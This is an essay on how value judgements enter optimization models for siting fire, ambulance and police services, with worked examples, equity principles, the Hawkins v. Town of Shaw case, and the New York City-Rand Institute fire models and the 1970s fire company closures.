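# Value Choices in the Optimization of Fire, Ambulance and Police Services

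## How an allocation model works and where value choices enter it

An allocation model for emergency services is a mathematical procedure that helps a city decide where to station ambulances, patrol cars or fire companies (crews with one engine or ladder truck each). Planners supply a map, a record of past calls, the number of vehicles and a definition of good service. A computer searches for the arrangement that scores best under that definition. *Fire Service Location-Allocation Models*, a 1972 guide for planners from the US National Bureau of Standards, describes some early cases. In 1951 David Valinsky applied statistical methods to the placement of New York's fire companies. In 1958 Glasgow, which planned to demolish and rebuild its centre, asked Britain's Home Office to help choose sites for new fire stations.

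Vehicles are scarce, so moving a crew closer to one neighbourhood usually moves it away from another. Planners can measure how long drives take and how often fires break out, but no measurement can settle how many minutes of delay in one district are worth a minute saved in another. Someone has to make that value judgement before a model can produce any result. The judgement may take the form of a weight, a time limit or a choice of data that few residents ever see.

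### The parts of a model

Every such model contains decisions, an objective function, constraints and data. The decisions are whatever the planner can change, such as the site of each station. The objective function is the quantity the planner wants to maximize or minimize. A constraint is a condition every acceptable allocation must meet, even if meeting it worsens the objective.

The simplest model in the Bureau's guide places one fire engine. The analyst divides the city into demand zones, which are areas of similar land use, and treats every fire in a zone as if it broke out at a single "focal point". Next come a list of possible station sites and an estimate of the driving time from each site to each focal point. Each focal point also gets a weight, in this case the number of alarms the analyst expects there in a year. The best site *j* is the one that achieves

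$$\min_{j} \sum_{i} a_i\, t_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ is the number of alarms at point *i* and $t_{ij}$ is the driving time to it from site *j*. In words: for each site, multiply alarms by minutes, add up the products, and pick the site with the smallest sum. The formula rests on assumptions that the Bureau's analysts listed openly. The engine is always free when an alarm comes in, one engine is enough for any fire, and the harm from delay grows in a straight line with time. They thought this good enough for many small communities, and they relaxed some of the assumptions in later versions.

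*Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) gives the general form of problems like this one:

$$\max_{d}\ \{\, W(U(d)) \;:\; d \in S \,\}$$

Here *d* is the decision and *S* is the set of decisions that the budget and other constraints allow. *U* gives the result of a decision for each person or group, and *W*, the social welfare function, combines these results into one score. Values can enter at five points: the outcome that *U* measures, the way *W* combines the results, the choice of which areas or groups get their own result, the constraints that define *S*, and the demand records that supply the data.

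### One ambulance, two towns

A small example shows how much these choices matter. Towns A and B are 20 minutes apart on a straight road. Of every 100 emergency calls, 90 come from A and 10 from B, and the county has one ambulance. Response time is the time from a call to the arrival of help, and travel time is the part the crew spends driving. For simplicity, suppose the crew is always free and leaves as soon as a call comes in, so response time equals travel time. With the ambulance *x* minutes from A, the mean response time is 0.9*x* + 0.1(20 − *x*), or 2 + 0.8*x* minutes. Coverage is the share of calls the crew can reach within a set time, here 8 minutes.

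| Ambulance's distance from A | Wait in A | Wait in B | Mean wait | Calls reached within 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min (in A) | 0 min | 20 min | 2.0 min | 90% |
| 4 min | 4 min | 16 min | 5.2 min | 90% |
| 8 min | 8 min | 12 min | 8.4 min | 90% |
| 10 min (midway) | 10 min | 10 min | 10.0 min | 0% |
| 12 min | 12 min | 8 min | 11.6 min | 10% |
| 20 min (in B) | 20 min | 0 min | 18.0 min | 10% |

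A planner who wants the lowest mean wait puts the ambulance in A, which leaves B's residents waiting 20 minutes. One who wants to minimize the longest wait puts it midway between A and B. Per 100 calls, moving the ambulance from A to the midpoint reduces the total wait for B's callers by 100 minutes and increases it for A's callers by 900.

In the coverage column, every site from A itself to a point 8 minutes out scores 90%, although the mean wait quadruples over that stretch and B's wait falls by 8 minutes. Two minutes further on, the score drops to zero, even though this is the only site where nobody waits more than 10 minutes. A county that published only its coverage figure could move the ambulance a long way without any visible effect, or make a defensible move and appear to have abandoned everyone.

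### Where the value choices sit

Response time is a proxy, a measurable quantity that planners use in place of the outcome that matters, which for someone calling an ambulance is survival or relief from pain. The Bureau's formula counts the step from 2 minutes to 3 as exactly as bad as the step from 12 to 13, which is doubtful for a patient whose heart has stopped. Later ambulance models replace minutes with a survival function, a curve giving the chance of survival for each response time. Fire models have a similar problem. When the Bureau's analysts worked with East Lansing, Michigan, on a project that began in 1968, they wanted the model to give more weight to some buildings than to others. Rather than try to define the expected damage, they relied on city and fire department staff, who met for two days and ranked how important it was to protect typical buildings, including schools, churches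 and single-family houses. The analysts then fitted equations that linked the average judgement to a building's characteristics. The procedure was sensible and more candid than most, but someone who later read the equations would have seen only coefficients, not the argument over churches and schools.

In the two-town case, minimizing total waiting time always puts the ambulance in A, never between the towns, because the average wait rises steadily with every minute the ambulance moves away from A. If the county decides that B's residents are frailer and counts each of their calls several times over, the best site stays at A until the multiplier passes nine, then jumps all the way to B. Getting an intermediate answer requires changing the form of the objective, for instance by adding a term for inequality. *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies in New York* does this with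 a trade-off parameter. It also matters whether fairness applies to each call or to averages over time. If the ambulance spends alternate days in A and B, each town's average wait is 10 minutes, the same as with a midway base, but coverage is 50% instead of zero, and on any given day one town waits 20 minutes.

**The areas compared.** If the model counts towns instead of calls, a base in A ties with a base in B, because each covers one town out of two. Setting separate standards for separate areas has an even larger effect. Chanta (2011), in *Improving Quality of Service in EMS Systems by Reducing Disparities*, describes the most widely used US response-time standard as 90% of calls within 8 minutes 59 seconds in urban areas and within 14 minutes 59 seconds in rural ones. If the county classes B as rural and gives it a 15-minute limit, any base from 5 to 8 minutes outside A covers 100% of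 calls, though B's residents still wait 12 to 15 minutes. Boundaries also hide differences, since a model that treats a whole zone as one point cannot show that the farms at its edge wait longer than the main street.

Chanta found that in a semi-rural county, a model that only maximized coverage left most of the rural zones uncovered. To remedy this, she tried adding each of three objectives to coverage: shorten the longest distance from an uncovered zone to its nearest station, minimize the number of uncovered rural zones, or minimize the number of uncovered zones of any kind. She offered all three because she thought no measure of fairness for ambulance systems was universally accepted.

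The constraints also involve value choices. Suppose the county keeps the lowest mean as its objective but rules that nobody may wait more than 12 minutes. The best site moves from A to a point 8 minutes out, and the mean rises to 8.4 minutes. If the limit is lowered to 11 minutes, coverage collapses. Below 10, no site qualifies, so the county must buy a second ambulance or break its own rule. Such a limit gives B a guarantee that no benefit to A can override, which is a strong moral position even though it may look like a technical setting in the code. The Bureau's guide includes a softer form, in which the analyst adds a penalty to the objective whenever a travel time exceeds its limit. A huge penalty works like a prohibition, while a moderate one lets the model exceed the limit if A gains enough.

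Constraints can also exclude options before the calculation begins. In Glasgow, Jane Hogg of the Home Office chose to minimize the total journey time of all engines, including reinforcements, but her method could compare only the sites on her initial list, all of which satisfied the political constraints.

The weights usually come from logs of past calls, which omit emergencies that nobody phoned in, such as when a family expected a long wait and drove to hospital. Suppose all 90 emergencies in A lead to calls, but only 10 of the 20 in B do. B then has about 18% of the emergencies, but a planner who works from the log gives each of them half the weight of an emergency in A. Forecasting also involves choices. Hogg could not rely on old fire records for a city that was about to change, so she predicted the fires of 1980 from the size of the residential and working-class populations.

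### Efficiency, equity and four aims

In these models, efficiency means the best total or average result for the whole population from given resources. Equity means fairness in how a service is distributed, but the term is vague until someone specifies which kind of fairness. *Notes on alternative conceptions of equity*, Vernez's 1978 paper for the RAND research institute, examines five principles for public services, based on utilitarianism, need, equality, contentment with one's own share, and the position of the worst-off. In practice, planners have mostly built four aims into their models.

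The *lowest average* is the efficiency aim. The best argument for it is also about fairness, because it counts every call equally, whoever makes it. A person who knew that nine in ten emergencies happen in A, but not where the next one would be, would choose the base in A. The argument weakens once people know where they live, because the residents of B are always the ones who lose out.

*Maximin* means making the worst result as good as possible. In the two-town case it selects the midway site. The reason for it is that each person in B who would wait 20 minutes has a graver complaint than anyone in A who would wait 10, and adding up many smaller complaints does not answer the grave one. *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* (2025) cites a 1994 review by Marsh and Schilling, who called the maximum distance the earliest and most frequently used equity measure in the siting of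 facilities and tied it to the philosopher John Rawls. The usual objection concerns cost. One cabin at the end of a mountain track can drag the ambulance away from everybody else and still be badly served. *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource* (2015) describes a variant, Kalai-Smorodinsky fairness, which judges each party's result against the best that party could ever have had, so the cabin no longer dictates the answer merely because it is remote. (The price of fairness in the title is the share of total benefit lost when a fair allocation replaces the one with the highest total.)

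*Equal service* gives everyone the same response time, or as near to it as the map permits. It treats residents as equal citizens, is easy to check, and leaves officials little room for favours. In the two-town case it selects the midway site, as maximin does. The two rules differ if the midway site is unavailable and the county must choose between a base 9 minutes from A and 14 from B, and a base off the main road that is 15 minutes from both. Strict equality favours the second base, even though both towns would wait longer, while maximin favours the first. I doubt many residents of B would welcome an extra minute's wait for the sake of equality, so equality probably works best as one consideration among others.

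*Service in proportion to need* sends more resources to places with greater danger. The strongest reason for this aim is that rescue services exist to deal with danger, and equal provision leaves people in more dangerous places less safe. For example, dense wooden housing burns more readily than scattered brick houses, so the same fire cover leaves the people in the wooden houses at higher risk. But someone has to define and measure need, and the districts that rank highest depend on whether the measure is calls, poverty, age or the condition of buildings.

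Researchers continue to add ways of measuring fairness. *Minimizing Inequity in Facility Location Games* (2026) lists "envy", the largest difference between any two people's distances to a facility, and a ratio between the best-off and the worst-off. *Optimization-based strategic planning for geographical healthcare accessibility in developing countries* (2026) reports that some health planners even out the load on clinics, while others raise the lowest level of service in any patient zone. These measures can rank the same two sites in opposite orders.

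### Savas and the town of Shaw

These value choices predate artificial intelligence. In 1978 the management scholar E. S. Savas complained in *On Equity in Providing Public Services* that management scientists had generally neglected equity while studying efficiency and effectiveness. He identified equal payments, equal outputs, equal inputs and equal satisfaction of demand as four principles a city could use to distribute services fairly. Formulas based on these principles contradict one another. For example, two districts with the same number of fire companies have equal inputs, but if one is hilly and spread out, its residents will wait longer, so the outputs are unequal. Savas traced the contradictions to the different values behind the formulas and concluded that choosing among values is ultimately a political process.

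A federal court had already faced the same problem in a town that used no model. Shaw, Mississippi, had about 2,500 residents, 1,500 black and 1,000 white, living in almost completely segregated neighbourhoods. Black residents sued over paving, street lights, sewers, drainage, water mains and fire hydrants. Chief Judge Ready (1969) dismissed the case in *Hawkins v. Town of Shaw, Mississippi*. He accepted that the town had chosen streets for paving by "general usage, traffic needs and other objective criteria" and found that no black resident had ever asked for more services. He told the plaintiffs to seek their remedy at the ballot box.

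The appeals court reversed him. Judge Tuttle (1971), in *Hawkins v. Town of Shaw Mississippi*, looked first at the results. Black families occupied nearly 98% of the homes on unpaved streets, and all the town's brighter mercury-vapour lamps were in white neighbourhoods. He then tested the supposed criteria against the evidence. The engineer who recommended streets for paving had never surveyed which ones carried the most traffic. The engineer said that streets in black neighbourhoods lacked the 50-foot right of way he considered necessary, but most streets in Shaw had only 30 to 40 feet, and the town had paved most of the narrow ones in white neighbourhoods.

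Other parts of the dispute resemble an argument about a model's inputs. Shaw claimed a firm policy of running sewers to all new subdivisions, for both races. Tuttle doubted that the policy existed, and held that a rule applied equally to new areas would still preserve the effects of past discrimination, because nearly a fifth of black residents had no sewer. Ready had blamed the gap on the lack of any law requiring indoor plumbing. Tuttle called that circular, since families could install plumbing more easily once a sewer reached them, and so the lack of sewers reduced the demand that would have justified building them. On fire hydrants the two judges used different measures. Ready compared what Savas calls outputs, citing equal insurance rates in all residential areas and no known fire losses due to a lack of hydrants. Tuttle compared inputs, meaning what the town had installed, and found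 black neighbourhoods worse off.

Tuttle required no proof that officials had meant to discriminate. He measured the town's services against those in the white neighbourhoods and ordered the town to submit a plan for removing the disparities. The full Fifth Circuit reaffirmed the judgment in *Hawkins v. Town of Shaw, Mississippi* (1972), but warned that not every difference in local services would justify a federal case. The plaintiffs' lawyers had estimated that the work would cost $250,000; the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights later put the cost to the town at several million dollars.

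The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this legal theory in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a case about a test for police recruits. It listed *Hawkins* among the decisions it disagreed with, to the extent that they had treated proof of a discriminatory purpose as unnecessary. Unequal results could still be evidence of such a purpose, but they would no longer be enough on their own to show a violation of the Constitution's equal protection guarantee.

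## New York's fire models, 1968–1976: a trade-off written as a number

While the Shaw case went through the courts, analysts in New York were building the kind of model that Shaw lacked. Fire alarms in New York rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while the city's firefighting resources stayed almost constant. Some companies went out more than 8,000 times a year, or nearly once an hour. The fire department's operating costs were growing by over 20% a year, largely because of pay rises for its 14,000 firefighters. These figures come from *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004), a history by two Columbia University professors. It is an insider's account, because Peter Kolesar helped build the models.

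Fredrick Hayes, Mayor John Lindsay's budget director, wanted a research institute that would work on the city's problems as RAND worked on military ones. RAND was a think tank that grew out of wartime research for the Air Force. Hayes asked the Ford Foundation to pay for the institute and, when that failed, went to RAND, which wanted civilian work. The Fire Project began in January 1968 and lasted until the New York City-Rand Institute closed in September 1975.

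Lindsay had not consulted the city's agencies. Some of their staff thought the researchers were spies for City Hall, and the unions called them efficiency experts with stopwatches. The institute mostly avoided publicity and tried to make other people look good. This was probably a sensible way to survive in New York politics, but it gave residents little chance to learn what the models were meant to achieve. After several years, the institute recognized that it had no constituency outside the mayor's office.

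The researchers' first assignment was the department's alarm network, a telegraph system that dated from the days of horse-drawn engines, but they soon decided that where to place fire companies mattered more. The main questions, as Ignall, Kolesar, Swersey and colleagues (1975) put them in *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, were how many companies the city needed, where they should go, and how many should answer an alarm of unknown severity. The team slept in firehouses, rode to fires and spent months cleaning up five years of punch-card alarm records that nobody had ever analysed.

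### Response time as the proxy

The team had no reliable way to calculate how many deaths a given firehouse would prevent, so it used response time as a proxy. *The Deployment of Emergency Services* (Walker, 1975), a guide to the institute's models, defines response time as the time from the call to the unit's arrival at the scene. Moving a firehouse generally changes only the travel time, so the models deal almost entirely with that. They leave out dispatching delays and the minutes a crew may need to climb to an upper floor.

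Travel time was a useful measure because analysts could record it, compare it between districts and predict how it would change if a company moved. The RAND researchers openly acknowledged its weakness in a 1975 journal article, quoted by Thomson (2012) in the trade magazine *Fire Engineering*. They presumed that shorter response times would save lives and property, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown".

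That admission matters less when a new plan gets engines to every district sooner, because a planner then needs to know only that speed helps. But if the plan makes engines faster in one district and slower in another, the planner has to know how much each minute is worth in each place. Nearly all the hard decisions in New York were of this second sort. Edward Blum, who had led the Fire Project, still listed the value of a faster response among the field's open problems in *Analysis, Planning, and Management of Urban Emergency Services* (1975), written a month after the institute closed. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) reported initial findings on distance and fire damage.

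The team's other main measure was workload. In the parts of the city with the most fires, the department began in November 1972 to send fewer companies to alarms that were likely to be minor, which spared exhausted crews and kept more engines free. Such a policy could do harm in a city that lacked New York's reasons for it. *An Approach to Solving Municipal Emergency Service Deployment Problems* (Walker, 1974) describes how neighbouring Yonkers had cut its response to street-box alarms between noon and midnight to one engine and one ladder truck. Officials thought they had a false-alarm problem, but the city had fewer than five false alarms a day, and its busiest company made about three runs a day. The analysts advised Yonkers to send two engines and two ladder trucks. The busiest company would then make less than one extra run a day, and about 100 building fires a year would get a better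 response.

### The square-root law

After many days in a room covered with maps of firehouses and fires, Kolesar wondered why there was no simple general law of fire protection. He mentioned this to Blum, who immediately replied that response distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of companies, because distance scales with the square root of area. They spent months developing and testing the idea, then published it in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances* (Kolesar and Blum, 1973).

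The reasoning is short. If *N* available companies are spread over a region of *A* square miles, each has a patch of *A*/*N* square miles around it. The typical drive to a fire is proportional to the width of that patch, and the width of a patch is proportional to the square root of its area. So the average distance from a fire to the nearest available company is

$$D = c\sqrt{\frac{A}{N}}$$

where *c* depends on the street layout and on how the companies are placed.

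A city needs four times as many companies to halve the average distance. Adding a fifth company to a region shortens the average distance by about 11%, while adding a forty-first to a region of the same size shortens it by about 1%. When a department has to close companies, each closure therefore looks almost harmless in the places that have the most.

Companies at one fire cannot answer the next alarm, so the working version of the law subtracts them:

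$$D = k\sqrt{\frac{A}{M-b}}, \qquad b = \lambda S$$

Here *M* is the number of companies assigned to the region and *b* is the average number that are busy. The analyst calculates *b* by multiplying the hourly number of alarms, *λ*, by the total hours that companies spend on an average alarm, *S*. Walker's example is a region of four square miles with ten companies, one of them busy, and a constant *k* of 0.5. The average distance is 0.5 × √(4/9), or a third of a mile. In practice *k* was about 0.55 for the nearest fire company and 0.94 for the second nearest, with little variation between the cities where the institute worked.

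The proof assumes an infinite region with alarms spread evenly over it, companies placed on a regular grid or at random, and vehicles that follow simple routes. No city meets these assumptions, but Walker reports that the law held up remarkably well against simulations and real data, as long as more than two companies were free on average. The law gives only a regional average and doesn't account for particular firehouses or for a river that engines cannot cross.

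Subtracting the average number of busy companies can also mislead. Suppose a region has ten companies, with one busy in the quiet half of the day and seven busy in the other half, for an average of four. Seven-eighths of the alarms come in the busy half, when only three companies are free, so the true mean distance is about a third longer than the formula gives using the daily average. An analyst can avoid this error by running the formula separately for each part of the day, as the team did in its long-range planning. New York kept the same number of companies on duty around the clock even though alarms peaked in the evening, and the firefighters' union defeated every staffing plan the team devised to change this.

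### From miles to minutes

Nobody in the department knew how fast its engines travelled. In the summer of 1971, fifteen companies timed more than 2,000 runs with stopwatches. The union resisted at first, and some watches hit firehouse walls or fell off trucks.

*T* is the travel time in minutes and *D* the distance in miles. Walker gives these average values, which fitted several cities surprisingly well:

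$$T = \begin{cases} 2.10\sqrt{D} & \text{if } D \le 0.38 \\ 0.65 + 1.70\,D & \text{if } D \ge 0.38 \end{cases}$$

On a short trip the engine speeds up for the first half and slows down for the second without ever reaching cruising speed, so travel time grows with the square root of the distance. On a longer trip each extra mile adds 1.7 minutes, or about 35 miles an hour. In Walker's example, the first engine travels a third of a mile in about 1.2 minutes. *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances*, the journal article on the experiment, reports that traffic and the hour of day had only minor effects on speed. Kolesar's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times* (1975) then combined the two steps into one equation that predicts a region's average travel time from its area, companies, alarm rate and time spent per alarm.

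The insurance rating organization ISO still uses RAND's travel-time equation to estimate how long fire engines take to arrive, according to *Estimating the Travel Time of Fire Apparatus*, an MTAS guide for local officials in Tennessee.

### Rider's trade-off parameter

An analyst can use these formulas to predict how any division of companies between regions will affect travel times, but not to decide which division is best. Walker's 1974 paper, first given as a talk to the institute's trustees, illustrates the choice with an imaginary city that has ten companies and two regions of equal size, one with many fires and one with few. The city minimizes total response time to all fires by putting eight companies in the busy region and two in the quiet one, but it gives both regions the same average response time by putting five in each.

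Walker disliked both extremes. With five companies in each region, crews in the busy one would be overworked and slow to arrive while crews in the quiet one sat in their firehouses. With eight companies in the busy region and two in the quiet one, people in the quiet region would wait a very long time, and he doubted they would accept it. They paid taxes, probably more than people in the busy region did, and he thought they should not be "so severely penalized for being careful".

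People in the busy region could have answered these moral arguments. The argument from taxes assumes that residents buy fire protection, which gives richer districts a stronger claim. The argument from carefulness assumes that people with many fires around them have been careless, but a tenant may have no control over the wiring or what happens in the flat below. Walker concluded, more cautiously, that there was no single correct answer and that most departments ended up with a compromise.

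Kenneth Rider, another Columbia academic on the team, expressed the compromise as a number, the trade-off parameter *P*. A fire chief can vary *P* to try a range of objectives instead of choosing one in advance. At *P* = 0, the model makes average travel times equal across regions. At *P* = 1, it minimizes the average travel time to all incidents. Values in between produce compromises, and as *P* rises above 1, the model moves towards giving every company the same workload.

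Thomas (1977), in *Application of Fire Protection Models in Urban Planning*, a master's thesis, describes the objective as a weighted sum of regional travel times raised to a power. The following reconstruction produces the right result at each of the settings Walker lists:

$$\min_{n_1, n_2, \ldots}\ \sum_i \lambda_i\, T_i^{\,1/P} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

For each region *i*, *λᵢ* is the alarm rate, *nᵢ* the number of available companies and *Tᵢ* the average travel time. At *P* = 1, the sum is the total travel time to all alarms. As *P* approaches zero, the exponent becomes very large and the slowest region dominates the sum. The model then keeps moving companies to that region until it is no longer the slowest.

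The square-root law gives the allocation at each of these settings. Suppose travel time is proportional to distance. Equal travel times then require *A*/*n* to be the same everywhere, so each region gets available companies in proportion to its area, however many fires it has. For the lowest average, consider what one more company would save in each region. The saving is proportional to

$$\frac{\lambda_i\, A_i^{1/2}}{n_i^{3/2}}$$

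If one more company would save more time in the Bronx than in Queens, the city can lower the average by moving a company from Queens to the Bronx. At the best allocation the savings are therefore equal, which means that

$$n_i \ \propto\ \lambda_i^{2/3} A_i^{1/3}$$

A region with eight times the alarms of another, and the same area, gets four times as many companies. This is Walker's eight–two split.

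The table applies the reconstructed formula to two equal areas with 100 available companies, where one area has eight times as many alarms as the other. It shows how average distance changes compared with a 50/50 split.

| *P* | Companies (busy / quiet) | Busy area's distance | Quiet area's distance | Mean over all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ¼ | 67 / 33 | −13% | +22% | −9.4% |
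| ½ | 74 / 26 | −18% | +38% | −11.5% |
| 1 | 80 / 20 | −21% | +58% | −12.2% |
| Very large | 89 / 11 | −25% | +112% | −9.8% |

Moving from equal travel to the lowest average reduces the mean distance by about 12% and lengthens the quiet area's drives by about 58%. Most of the reduction comes before *P* reaches ½. Raising *P* from ½ to 1 shortens the mean by less than 1%, while drives in the quiet area become another 14% longer. A chief who saw this table might well stop at ½. Simply telling the computer to find the lowest average would not show how little that last increase in *P* shortens the mean.

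If each area covers 25 square miles, these percentages mean that the 80/20 split saves people in the busy area about 9 seconds per alarm and makes people in the quiet area wait about 23 seconds longer. Whether either difference matters depends on how delay affects losses, which the team had not measured.

Some of the technical settings also affect the outcome. Rider's program used a simple power curve for travel time instead of the two-part curve. If time grew with the square root of distance, as it does on short trips, achieving the lowest average would take 84 companies in the busy area instead of 80. Thomas's version also has a weight for each region, which a department could use to count alarms in dangerous buildings more heavily. At *P* = 0 these weights have no effect, because the model equalizes travel times regardless of what is at stake in each region.

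Rider (1975), in *Introduction to a method for the allocation of fire companies*, described the efficient extreme as minimizing total fire risk in the city. *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies in New York* (1976) described it as minimizing citywide travel time. The later description is more accurate because the model calculates travel time.

Rider also found that one value of the parameter gave results close to New York's existing allocation. This match made the model more credible to fire officers and meant that decades of separate decisions had added up to something like a consistent policy. It did not show that the policy was good, because history, politics and habit had shaped the allocation, and a parameter value chosen to reproduce it would reflect the same influences.

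Rider's method let the user try a value of *P*, look at the travel times and workloads, and try another until the result seemed satisfactory. This is an honest way to present a trade-off, and better than hiding it inside a single "optimal" plan. But it also lets a user choose the standard of fairness to get the answer they want. A resident who saw only the final list of companies could not have told whether the chief had settled on *P* first or had adjusted it until a particular firehouse stayed open.

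### What equal travel times do to busy districts

The equal-travel-time setting can work against the disadvantaged when a city is making cuts, although it sounds like the one that protects them. Suppose the two-area city has 80 available companies in the busy area and 20 in the quiet one, and must cut ten. A chief who wants the lowest average travel time takes eight from the busy area and two from the quiet one, while a chief who wants equal travel times takes all ten from the busy area, because drives there are half as long. The citywide mean distance is the same under both rules to within about 0.1%. Residents who saw only the citywide average, which is the figure New York's fire department publishes, could not tell which rule the chief had followed.

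Thomson describes this as a cycle. When budgets grow, the city adds companies where fires are most frequent, which shortens response times there. When budgets shrink, those short response times make the same places appear to have more companies than they need. These places are often poor. Across New York census tracts between 2002 and 2010, Thomson found that 22% of residents lived in poverty in tracts with ten or more serious fires, compared with 14% in the others.

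Still, there is a serious case for taking companies from the busy area. Removing ten there lengthens its average drive by 7%, whereas removing ten from the quiet area would lengthen drives there by 41% and add more total travel time across all alarms. But this comparison leaves out that the busy area has far more fires at which a few seconds could matter, that its buildings may burn faster, and that its crews are more tired. Ignall and Urbach (1975), in *The Relationship between Fire-Fighting Unit Availability and the Number of Units Dispatched*, documented another difference: under a common dispatching policy, an alarm in a busy district brings fewer units on average because more of them are already out. Rider's model included this relationship, but the travel time of the *first* engine does not reflect it.

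The parametric model had a partial safeguard. Before it applied the trade-off parameter, it gave each region enough companies to handle its average workload. If 16 companies were busy on average in one area and two in the other, a city that had 118 companies and wanted equal travel times would put 66 in the busy area and 52 in the quiet one. Under that equal-travel setting, extra alarms brought a region only the additional companies needed to handle the added workload.

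The team dealt with differences in danger mainly by comparing regions with similar hazards. Analysts divided the city into regions, each with fairly uniform alarm rates, hazards to life and property, and other firefighting problems. They looked for regions with good response times and asked whether one could lose a company and still do as well as other regions "of the same hazard", a phrase Thomson quotes from the 1975 article. A tenement district would thus compete for engines with other tenement districts, and a suburb with other suburbs. Ignall and colleagues probably had this kind of balance in mind when they wrote that the changes of 1972 had made the distribution of companies "more equitable".

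Comparing districts within hazard classes improved on a single standard for the whole city, and it added need to a method that otherwise measured only response times. But it left two decisions to judgement. The first was how to draw the classes, since a district's treatment could depend on which class it was put in. If the classes reflected buildings more than the frequency of fires, a tenement district with three times the alarms of others in its class, and correspondingly more companies, would look overprovided. The second was how much faster engines should reach the most hazardous class than the least hazardous one. Comparisons within a class cannot settle this, because they would show no disparity if a city served all its tenement districts equally badly.

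### Choosing the firehouses

The parametric model gave each region a number of companies but could not evaluate particular addresses. The team built the firehouse siting model to do that, and Green and Kolesar consider it the simplest and most influential of the team's models. The user proposes an arrangement of firehouses, and the program calculates what would happen under it but does not search for the best arrangement.

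The program holds map coordinates for every firehouse and "alarm box" (a point where incidents occur). It measures the distance from each firehouse to each box, either along a right-angled street grid or in a straight line multiplied by 1.15 to allow for bends. It converts these distances to travel times and assigns each box to its closest company. Then it compares the current and proposed arrangements for the whole city, for each region, for the boxes whose service would change, and for special hazards that the user has marked as needing a fast response. It prints average times, the longest time and the expected times to serious fires for each group.

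A planner therefore gets different answers depending on the measure used. An average that gives every alarm box equal weight favours spread-out districts, while an average over serious fires favours districts where such fires are more common. Walker's guide leaves the choice of measure to the user, which was reasonable, but it let a city pick the measure that suited its plan. In Trenton, New Jersey, the institute showed officials how to get about the same protection with 22% fewer engine companies. An analyst in the city administration then used the model to find several other, more politically acceptable arrangements.

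Yonkers shows the model at its best. In one region an engine could take up to 5½ minutes to reach a fire in the north, while the longest time in another engine's district was under three minutes. Walker asked whether this was fair and said the answer depended on local values. Moving one company, Engine 10, slightly north would cut the region's longest time to 4½ minutes, but it would give that crew less work and others more. The fire department and the budget director agreed to the move, and the city bought the site. Walker left the city to decide whether to put a ladder truck in the new firehouse. It would have reduced the longest wait for a truck from 6.1 minutes to 4.3, but it would have cost over $450,000 a year and been one of the least busy companies in Yonkers.

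The siting model's strongest assumption is that every company is in its firehouse when an alarm comes in and that the closest one always goes. Unlike the square-root and parametric models, it does not subtract busy companies. Walker thought the results were useful as long as an average company was available at least 90% of the time. In Yonkers, two alarms overlapped less than 2% of the time, so the assumption was harmless. But in Brooklyn, 20 or 25 alarms were sometimes in progress at once on a summer evening. A company that made 8,000 runs a year would have been available 90% of the time only if its runs averaged under seven minutes. For such districts the institute had a full simulation that tracked every company from alarm to alarm, but it needed far more data. The siting model was central to the department's choice of which companies to close during the budget crisis of the 1970s, though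 other considerations, some of them openly political, also influenced the choice.

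## The New York fire company closures and the dispute over their effects

New York began closing fire companies before its budget collapsed. In 1971 Mayor Lindsay asked John O'Hagan, the chief of the fire department, for a few million dollars in savings, and O'Hagan turned to the RAND team. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* reports that in November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 companies, permanently moved seven others and began sending fewer companies to some alarms. Joe Flood, who wrote a book on the fires, describes the changes in his article *Why the Bronx burned* (2010) as 13 closings and seven openings. The two accounts are consistent because each move counts as both a closing and an opening. According to Flood, the closings included some of the busiest companies in the South Bronx, and some of the openings were in suburban parts of Staten Island and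 the North Bronx.

Several of the companies that closed or moved in these years were "second sections", extra crews based with an overworked company. Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, an excerpt from their 1998 book, say that the unions used an arbitration over workload to make the city open 16 companies in poor neighbourhoods in 1968, most of them second sections. RAND's analysts doubted how much these helped. Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe, a member of the chief's family, explains why in *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*, her rebuttal of Flood's book. Dispatchers had to send a fixed number of engines to each alarm, and in the busiest districts they often could not find enough. After Engine 82 in the Bronx gained a second section, Engine 85, dispatchers often sent both to the same alarm to reach the required number. The extra crew did real work but gave Engine 82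 less rest than the unions had hoped. RAND proposed sending fewer engines at first and more if needed, which also made second sections look easier to cut.

By 1974 the city was in a severe budget crisis, and the office of the new mayor, Abraham Beame, explicitly asked for more closures. As comptroller, Beame had openly opposed the RAND institute. The city made two rounds of cuts that year and more in 1975 and 1976.

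In 1975 the city also cut engine crews from five firefighters to four and ladder crews from six to five. By the end of that year the standard response to an alarm had fallen from three engines and two ladder trucks to two of each. The department was also replacing its pull-lever alarm boxes with boxes that let a caller speak to a dispatcher. If nobody spoke, the dispatcher sent one engine, and later sent none at peak times. Wallace and Wallace point out that many callers did not know they had to wait for a voice, and that others could not make themselves heard over traffic or did not speak English.

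### Why the counts differ

Published totals for the closures range from 24 to 50, mostly because authors count different things over different periods. The Wallaces' figure of 35 comes from their earlier work, which Thomson (2012) summarizes.

| Source | Count | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* | 13 | November 1972 | 6 companies disbanded, 7 moved |
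| Green and Kolesar | 24 | To 1978 | Company locations closed; 10 of the companies disbanded |
| The Wallaces, in Thomson | 35 | 1972–1975 | Companies "cut" |
| Flood | 50 | 1970s | Units closed or moved |
| Wolfe | 28 | 1965–1977 | Companies disbanded, against 23 opened |

Green and Kolesar's count of ten disbanded companies looks too low, since the city disbanded six in 1972 and Wolfe names six second sections disbanded in 1974. Their total probably covers only changes made from the budget crisis onward. If so, adding the 13 changes of 1972 gives 37, about a tenth of the department, which matches the Wallaces' statement that closures and moves affected 10% of companies. Flood's 50 "units" may include special units such as fireboats and rescue squads, since the department disbanded 45 special units between 1965 and 1977.

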